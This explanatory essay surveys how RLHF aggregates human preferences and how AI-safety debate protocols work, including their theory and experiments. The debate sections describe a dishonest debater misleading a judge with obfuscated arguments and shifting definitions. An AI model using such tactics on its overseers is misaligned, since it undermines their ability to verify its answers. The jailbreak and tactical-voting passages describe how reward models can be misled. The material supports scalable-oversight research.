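A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Leaving it out saves each of them a little time, worth say 1 point. For the other 20%, the information may decide whether they can afford college, which is worth say 20 points. On average, including it gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

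The comparisons would come out the same way if the information were worth only half a point to the poorer students, and then leaving it out would be right. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns from such comparisons alone will, for some population, rank responses differently from their average value to users. However, if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response, the standard fit does rank responses by average value. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions on it vary far more than opinions on most sentences a chatbot might write.

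It is also debatable whether a rule should take strength of feeling into account at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Anyone who knew that stronger preferences counted for more would also have a reason to exaggerate.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average value a method can lose through this missing information. They give each person $i$ a value $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that each person chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

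$$P_i(y\succ y') = \sigma\big(s\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')]\big).$$

The sharpness $s$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time when $s$ is 1, and over 99% of the time when $s$ is 5. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average value they could have had.

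If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

This is 1.08 when $s$ is 1, 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and 5 when $s$ is 10. The developer does worse when people choose more reliably because their votes then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. If choices are noisy, a person with a strong preference picks their favourite noticeably more often than a person with a weak one, so vote shares roughly track average value. As choices become more reliable, this difference shrinks until both people pick their favourite nearly every time.

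In an example adapted from the proof, $s$ is 10 and there are 21 people. One person values response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 20 value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first person votes for $a$ practically always, and the others vote against it 52.5% of the time, so every response, including $a$, wins half its contests. Nobody can tell $a$ from the others by the votes, even though its average value is 0.048, five times their average of 0.0095.

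Standard reward modelling does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, its distortion is at least about $s$ for sharp choices, and at most about $s^2/4$. With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially in $s$. Exponential losses arise when one response dominates the comparisons but the reference model almost never produces it. The reward model mainly fits the comparisons involving that response and badly misjudges two others, which the policy must then choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether losses can be this large when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is closer to normal practice. All of these figures are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

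### Hidden context and tactical voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as which students are poor in the college example. The instructions given to annotators can be hidden context too. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model.

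Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A response that scores well on one criterion and terribly on the other gets a wide range. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from the standard model's 25% to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at picking out helpful answers to ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, since the same model made harmful choices 32% of the time when responses were judged by its average prediction. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them.

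Annotators can also create misleading data on purpose. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda rule rewards tactical voting, and the standard fit has the same problem. In the example of the hundred annotators with one version of each toast, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6. The 60 people who want A can lower B's score by claiming to prefer the solemn toast C to B, although they all like C least. If 21 of them do so, B's share against C drops from 100% to 79%, its Borda score falls to (0.40 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.595, and A wins. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot they rely on, or a campaign group that recruits such users, might have more.

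### Cycles and lotteries

Majority votes can contradict each other even when every annotator is honest and consistent. Suppose 40 annotators rank the toasts A > B > C, 35 rank them B > C > A, and the other 25 rank them C > A > B. The margin in each head-to-head contest is the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 to 35 | 0.30 |
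| B against C | 75 to 25 | 0.50 |
| C against A | 60 to 40 | 0.20 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce this loop, called a Condorcet cycle, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must also score above C. The standard fit still has to rank the three, and it puts B first because B has the highest Borda score (0.55, against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C), although 65 out of 100 people prefer A to B.

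Cycles may be common. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if three or more annotators rank responses at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. Real preferences aren't random, though the paper relaxes that assumption to let some responses be more popular than others. A cycle among bad responses also does little harm if one good response beats them all. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* adds that a more detailed internal representation can make cycles a bigger problem. A crude model that cannot tell two toasts apart has to give them the same score, so the cycle they belong to doesn't appear in its training problem. A finer model can distinguish the toasts, but then it has to fit a cycle of preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

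One way out is to stop insisting on a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities, one for each response, chosen so that no other response or lottery beats it on average. For the three toasts, let the lottery choose A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Against a rival who always offers A, it gains 0.20 whenever it draws C and loses 0.30 whenever it draws B. To break even against each of the three toasts, it needs

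$$0.2\,p_C = 0.3\,p_B, \qquad 0.3\,p_A = 0.5\,p_C, \qquad 0.5\,p_B = 0.2\,p_A.$$

The solution is 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. The lottery picks B, the toast that the standard fit puts first, least often.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that this rule suits language models, which already sample their responses at random. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, no matter how often developers include the other responses in the comparisons. Adding exact copies of a response makes no difference either, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

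To apply the idea to a whole chatbot, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. This takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, so it can represent a cycle. Training then becomes a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce the preferred response:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In practice, developers approximate it by training the policy against versions of itself. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a shift from training against a fixed opponent to this kind of self-play.

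Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues need only a few lines to prove it. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average value of a policy's responses. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens out, so two straight lines can enclose it, which gives

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s\,\big[L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\big], \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(s)-\frac12}{s}.$$

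At the equilibrium, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. When $\pi'$ is that policy, the left side is therefore at least zero, so $U(\pi')/U(\pi)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the minimum given earlier. The argument works for any reference model and any limit on drift, so Nash learning avoids the exponential losses.

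The lottery also has drawbacks. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance, which is harmless for a toast but hard to defend when a chatbot decides whether to refuse a request. Training two opponents that both keep changing is more complicated than maximising a fixed score, and the survey describes growing attention to whether such training converges. The lottery also doesn't specially protect minorities. In the original example, where 60 people rank A first and 40 rank it last, A is the Condorcet winner and the lottery picks it every time. Anyone who thinks the uncle should choose the inoffensive toast B will prefer the Borda rule here, and the lottery's lower worst-case distortion doesn't prove them wrong.

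### Protecting minorities and asking better questions

Developers who want to protect a minority can look for the policy that maximises the average reward of the group that does worst. This is the objective of MaxMin-RLHF, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions among methods that take account of groups. If the 60 joke-lovers value A at 1 and B at 0.8, and the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1, this rule chooses B, because B's worst result is 0.8 and A's is 0.

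To use such a rule, developers must decide which groups count, and a small group that dislikes every response can dominate the result. They must also compare satisfaction between groups. Bradley-Terry scores determine only the differences between responses, so someone has to choose a common zero point for all the groups.

Another approach is to ask each annotator more than one question. If a hundred people split 50 to 50 between two toasts, they might all be indifferent and choosing at random, or they might form two equal camps with strong views. One vote per person gives the same result in both cases. If each person judges the pair twice, the indifferent ones contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong views repeat their answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how many people hold each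 type of preference. Developers could then pursue almost any goal, such as favouring a response worth 2 points to everyone over one with the same average that is worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest.

This requires more annotation, and developers have to record who gave which answer. Many datasets discard that information. Jha examined four collections and found two unusable for comparing groups of annotators, because one kept no individual preferences and the other had no item judged by more than one person. Community Alignment is better suited, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator and at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. The aggregation rule must also take account of which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit on distortion applies to the Borda rule and to maximal lotteries however many comparisons each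 person makes, because both rules pool votes anonymously.

Some proposals replace the single score with several reward models, or adapt one to each user. The uncle could then get jokes and his niece something solemn. Halpern and colleagues caution that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also helps little when one user's choice affects others, as when someone asks for help with a burglary.

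People can also vote on the principles that guide an AI judge, and leave the judge to assess individual answers. Halpern and colleagues cite *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues aligned a language model with public input. The appeal is practical as well as democratic, since people can decide whether they want a chatbot to take sides in politics without reading thousands of its answers. Disagreement is also easier to see, because the principles are written down and anyone can object to them.

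But a vote on principles also needs an aggregation rule. If a principle needs 60% support to be included, one that matters a great deal to a tenth of the population will be left out, much like the Pell Grant. A vote also doesn't settle conflicts between popular principles, such as honesty and kindness when the uncle asks whether his unfunny toast is funny. An ordinary reward model trained on the judge's verdicts can still fail in the ways described above, including by reversing unanimous preferences.

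### How much of the disagreement is noise?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the standard method. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences from noise from causes such as inattention or unclear instructions. If most disagreement is noise, developers should average it out, and a single score is a sensible way to do so.

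Annotators often contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgements after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with probability $q$, two reports match with probability $(1-q)^2+q^2$, which is 0.68 when $q$ is 0.2. Two people with identical preferences would then also agree only 68% of the time. *TaP* cites 60% to 75% as a comparison range for agreement between annotators, so this much inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement researchers usually observe. The sample is small and covers only how a chatbot uses what it remembers about a user, so the error rate may differ elsewhere.

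Jha found that the two experts and the two crowdworkers in MultiPref chose opposite answers on 9.2% of the items where both pairs were unanimous. By the same arithmetic, this would happen on 11% of those items if all four annotators wanted the same thing and each misreported it a fifth of the time. The 9.2% figure alone therefore doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences.

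Reward models can also learn from noisy labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained on individual annotators' labels correctly predicted other individual labels about 60% of the time, but labels that three annotators agreed on about 71% of the time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the majority verdict of three annotators matched an individual's own label in 80% of cases for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. Neither figure could have been lower than 67%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. A model designed to imitate individual annotators from examples of their past judgements matched their labels in only 49% and 53% of cases, respectively. For now, predicting the consensus may serve many people better than trying to predict their individual preferences.

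Averages over many items are more stable still. Jha ranked six models by their win rates, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times, partly because the models were fairly far apart. Jha estimates that switching from one group's labels to the other's would have an 86% chance of changing the order of a ten-model ranking. A reward model also learns from individual labels rather than from the final ranking, so stable rankings are weak evidence that it has learned the right thing.

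Extra labels remove noise only when errors fall on both sides. The students who need the Pell Grant all prefer the same answer, so adding more votes would only make them more certain to lose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements they studied at least partly to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts, rather than to annotators' mistakes. This evidence comes from their own reading of small samples, and it also partly supports the argument for a single score. People do differ in how long they like answers to be, but an answer of medium length will annoy few of them. The case for a different rule is stronger when annotators disagree about whether to refuse a request, or when a minority has much more at stake.

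A single score does not show developers which cases are contested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A version that predicted a range of scores was better at telling the two apart, so developers could keep the ordinary score where people mostly agree and handle contested prompts differently. If a request for a wedding toast is ambiguous, for example, the chatbot could ask what kind of wedding it is before writing. However, the researchers found that the AI judges in the tests they examined tended to mark models down for asking such questions.

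## How does a debate produce a verdict, and when can it be trusted?

The voting rules in the last two sections rely on people who can read two answers and say which they prefer. Debate is for people who cannot judge the answers unaided, like the relative who has a sixty-page survey and cannot tell whether its conclusion is right. Two AI systems argue until they have reduced their disagreement to one small question, and she only has to answer that question to decide the debate.

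### The rules of the game

Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, each system states an answer, the two exchange short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is always the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit by fooling the judge together.

Suppose Alice answers that the house is sound and Bob answers that it isn't. Bob says the roof leaks. Alice replies that the owner replaced the roof in 2019, and Bob replies that the invoice covers only the garage. The buyer cannot assess a roof, but she can read the invoice, and Bob wins if it mentions only the garage.

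Unlike in a courtroom, nobody assigns the sides, and both systems may give the same answer, so neither ever has to defend something false. To win, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, even if he leaves five others unanswered. A system that drops its line of argument loses. In the earlier holiday example, if the system arguing for Alaska switched to Hawaii, it would be admitting that Bali beat Alaska.

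These rules keep debates short. All the possible arguments about the house form an enormous tree, which branches wherever more than one reply is possible, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides always choose their best reply, the side that wins the debate would also win if the judge could examine the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead both systems to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, since a lie gives the opponent something to attack. After training, developers could then skip the debate and just take the system's answer.

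The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits in place of conversation. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels of an image the judge could not otherwise see. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine possible lies worked. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

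In those games the liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and a search algorithm with full access to the judge chose their moves. The result is therefore about the rules of the game, and doesn't show whether language models would learn to play it honestly.

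### Narrowing a large claim to a small one

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. With a limit of 1,024, the true count is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge can add, and can test one number for divisibility, but doesn't have time to test a thousand.

Alice must first divide her claim in two. She says that 97 of the primes lie below 512 and 76 lie above. The 97 is correct, so Bob challenges the 76. The upper range contains only 75 primes, so when Alice divides it, one of her two new figures must also be wrong. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds a single number is left, perhaps 1,007, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 1,007 is 19 times 53, and Alice loses. A range of a billion numbers would take thirty rounds.

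If Alice had said 172, she could have divided her claim truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no winning challenge. The same method works for any long chain of steps, such as a simulation. Alice states the situation at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he thinks contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

The judge's single ruling settles the whole count because Bob disputed nothing else. When he challenged the 76, he accepted the 97, which nobody checked again. So the ruling is only as reliable as Bob's ability to tell which half is wrong.

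### "There is" and "for all"

To work out how hard a question debate can settle, Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If Alice can propose a solution, the judge only has to check it, so the method can settle any question about whether there is a solution that passes the check. If Bob can then object, the question becomes whether there is a solution that, for all objections, passes the check. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all".

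A small game shows how the turns work. Alice, Bob and then Alice again each add 1 or 2 to a running total, and Alice claims that she can make the total exactly 4. In symbols, with every move equal to 1 or 2, she claims that

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad x+y+z=4.$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for all". The claim is true. Alice opens with 1, then answers a 1 with a 2 and a 2 with a 1, so the total is always 4. If she had claimed she could make the total exactly 3, Bob would have won by answering her 1 with a 2. The judge only adds three numbers and doesn't need to understand either player's strategy. With 99 moves there would be about $6\times10^{29}$ possible games, but the judge would still see only one of them and add 99 numbers.

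If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between optimal players can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps. The proof uses a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for all" with a quick check at the end. To see why the result is plausible, consider a computation that uses little memory. It may run for $2^n$ steps, but its state at any moment is short enough to write down. Alice states what she claims is the correct state at the midpoint, Bob chooses which half to challenge, and they repeat this on that half. After $n$ rounds, the judge only has to check one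 step.

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The analogy assumes optimal players with unlimited computing power and replaces the judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Halving also fails when the process involves chance, because a dishonest Alice can pick the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible even though the final result is extremely improbable.

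### An error that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string behaves, with one side defending a wrong answer. The researchers chose judges who reasoned carefully but struggled with physics questions easier than those being debated.

The dishonest side soon found tricks, and the researchers countered many of them with new rules. When debaters avoided giving precise answers, the researchers made them list explicit claims and chose one to argue about in each round. Other debaters used a vague term early and defined it only once they knew which meaning would help them. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that has not seen the later rounds and so cannot adjust its definitions to suit them. Because people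 can't be copied, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

The researchers could not stop one trick, which they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest side builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. In formal logic, it can defend a false statement $F$ by choosing any statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both $A$ and "if $A$ then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false, but nobody knows which. Each assertion can then be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and one error, which is equally likely to be in any of them.

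The honest debater may be quite sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show which step is false. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it is not prime. The dishonest side claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but to consistently identify which one, the honest side would have to find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

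The judge can't safely believe an honest debater who says only that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Checking a single step rarely helps, since every step of the correct argument is right and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and found about thirty steps in each before it was half finished. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the end of a branch.

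Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have verified with that power, which is far less than PSPACE. They trace the problem to the difference between knowing an answer and being able to explain it. For example, a physicist may trust an answer after years of seeing similar problems, but have no short argument for it that a layperson could check.

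Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they do not report how often the arguments misled judges, and they did not test systematically whether fresh experts could find the errors. It was less clear that such arguments helped the dishonest side in free-form debates, because that side had many other ways to confuse the judge. They also identified two kinds of argument that remain safe: those short enough to search for an error, and those robust enough to fail only if they contain many errors. Later protocols build on these two exceptions.

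### Writing out the whole argument

The first repair relies on short arguments. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes down every step of her reasoning. Bob either accepts the reasoning or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

If the reasoning has $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than $T$, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only modest effort. Obfuscation fails because Bob can read everything Alice writes. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out a check of each of the roughly $10^{308}$ candidates up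 to the number's square root.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for noisy judgements, in which a debater predicts how raters will split. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants it to exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the protocol puts the question to raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

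Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long review, so the guarantee also requires that if every prediction is off by at most $\delta$, the chance of reaching a given final answer changes by less than $K\delta$, for some number $K$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ instead of staying fixed, and the method saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. Even when $K$ is 1, Alice's prediction must come within 1/600 of the measured share, and the judge must collect millions of ratings on the disputed step.

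Whether the verdict can be trusted depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that Alice can write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. The second is that both systems predict human judgements accurately, because they rely on these predictions during the debate instead of asking anyone.

### How little the judge has to read

The same division of labour lets the judge ignore nearly all of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, to reach the right verdict.

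If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits could have reached at most $2^\ell$ different places, and all million input bits must be among them. Letting the judge look at random places lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Debate can bring the number of bits the judge reads close to the minimum. Suppose a circuit of $m$ logic gates could check a debate in the judge's place. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can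 settle by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each input length. This class includes every question that efficient debate can settle, so the judge needs to read very little for any of them.

According to the paper's conclusion, the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That estimate is a little low, since a checking circuit with a trillion gates would require 43 bits, but 43 is still very few. A more serious problem is that people don't understand a house survey by reading isolated bits of it. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. Whether the judge could read so little when Bob's computing power is limited is an open question.

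### Estimating instead of finding the error

If the two sides have to write everything out, debate loses much of its appeal, which was that they could focus on a small part of a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Their protocol lets the two sides focus on a small part again by giving Bob an easier job.

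Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find a false one and only states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Bob gave it probability $\hat p$, Alice's gain is

$$a\,(v-\hat p),$$

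where $a$ is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, $v$ is the judge's ruling, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims, so he loses if he contradicts himself and Alice predicts the direction.

Suppose Alice divides the claim that the house is sound into eight parts. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 7/8 chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says his estimate is too low, she gains 1/8 when the part is true, which happens seven times in eight, and loses 7/8 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, so Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is.

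Unfortunately, he can do the same to an honest argument. If the house is sound and all eight parts are true, Bob can still reject the conclusion by claiming that exactly one part is false. His probability for each part is then wrong by only 1/8, so Alice earns little by correcting him. If each part divides into eight again, for five levels, he can spread his doubt so that no single step is off by more than 1/32,768.

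The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a division into sub-claims $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For the eight-part argument, $\rho$ is 8 because one error is enough to make it fail. Suppose instead that a drug works if most published studies find that it does, and that 200 out of 300 do. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To reject the conclusion outright, Bob must doubt the 200 studies by an average of 1/4 each, and Alice can expose an error of that size. Here $\rho$ is 4, although there are 300 sub-claims.

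With $d$ levels of division, an honest Alice who knows the answers and uses stable divisions earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. If she is often wrong, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average clearly below this. His strategy does not depend on stability, so an unstable argument loses whether or not it is correct. The protocol can therefore reject true claims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer error. They suggest using a computer proof checker for mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and debate for fuzzier questions.

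The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so she may still win some debates with a wrong answer. Bob's strategy also has to be tailored to Alice's, so developers would need to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each division. This factor is about 17 million for eight sub-claims, and for 300 studies it is too large for the bound to be useful. The proof treats $q$ as a small fixed number, but stability helps most when $q$ is large. An early version of the theorem also defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, which the revision of July 2026 corrects.

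### Checking sub-claims at random

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Bob first checks whether small errors in her answers could too easily change the conclusion. If so, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using the protocol's probabilities, and the debate continues on it. The judge rules on the last sub-claim.

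Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when most do not. Then at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a 1/4 chance of picking one she is wrong about. If she had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about one paper would be enough to change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Her division would then be too sensitive, and she would lose even if all 50 did support the claim.

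To extend this to arguments other than majority votes, the protocol gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$. Call a set of answers critical if reversing all of them together would change the conclusion. Bob looks for the weights with the smallest total such that

$$\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\quad\text{for every critical set }B.$$

This smallest total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the division is stable in the earlier sense. Bob accepts the division only if the total is at most the debate's limit, also written $\rho$. He picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 3.9.

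The proof is short. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a critical set, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the answers add up to at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same argument applies at each later level, so after $d$ levels Alice loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$.

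Bob needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the parts. He doesn't need to know which answer is false, a requirement that left debate open to obfuscated arguments. Each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. The guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee held only on average.

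Winning one debate is still weak evidence for Alice's answer, so a developer should not trust an answer on that basis alone. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are two levels, a wrong answer may survive a single debate 15 times out of 16. It would take 47 debates to catch it with 95% probability, and about 3,000 if there were five levels. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion small questions a full check would involve if each claim were split into 99 sub-claims at each of five levels.

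There is little room to improve the protocol for arguments of a given sensitivity, because the paper proves that any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of $\rho^d$ answers. This count includes answers that Bob works out himself by predicting what a person would say, so it is consistent with the earlier result that the judge may need to answer only a few. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements, and the paper leaves open what that knowledge could be.

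### The judge's last answer

In these theorems, the judge's final ruling is right by definition, apart from the random noise the 2023 protocol allows for, but real judges have biases. Irving and colleagues worry that people accept arguments that support what they already believe, and that Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both systems assume but the judge rejects.

A judge may also have to rule on an unfamiliar subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in an area of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debate might narrow to whether one sentence about "left adjoints" follows from three others. Someone who doesn't know what a left adjoint is might still be able to check the logic. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw,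 a question that only experiments with judges can answer.

Narrowing a dispute does nothing to solve the disagreement problem either. Alice and Bob may establish that the cellar floods about once every ten years, but one buyer would still call the house sound and another would not, and neither would be mistaken. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that before the debate begins, everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the answers about the parts into an answer about the whole. For the house, the buyers would have to agree among themselves on a rule that specifies how much flooding is too much.

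## Do debates lead judges to the right answer?

The theorems in the last section assume a reliable judge and skilled debaters. Since 2022, several groups have tested people and language models in these roles and counted how often the judge chose the right answer. Some found that debate made judges much more accurate, while others found no gain. The debaters in all of these studies relied on the skill they already had, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model by debate in 2026.

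### How researchers test a debate

To score a judge, researchers need questions they can answer and the judge can't. They usually take a question with one right and one wrong answer, give each debater one answer to defend, and ask the judge to choose after reading the debate. This is a form of sandwiching, the design Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022.

These tests only loosely follow the game that Irving and colleagues proposed. One debater usually has to defend a falsehood, whereas in the original game both could give the true answer. The judge also weighs the whole transcript instead of ruling on one small point at the end. The experiments can therefore show whether hearing two opposing speakers helps a judge, but they are weak evidence about whether debaters can narrow a large claim to a small one.

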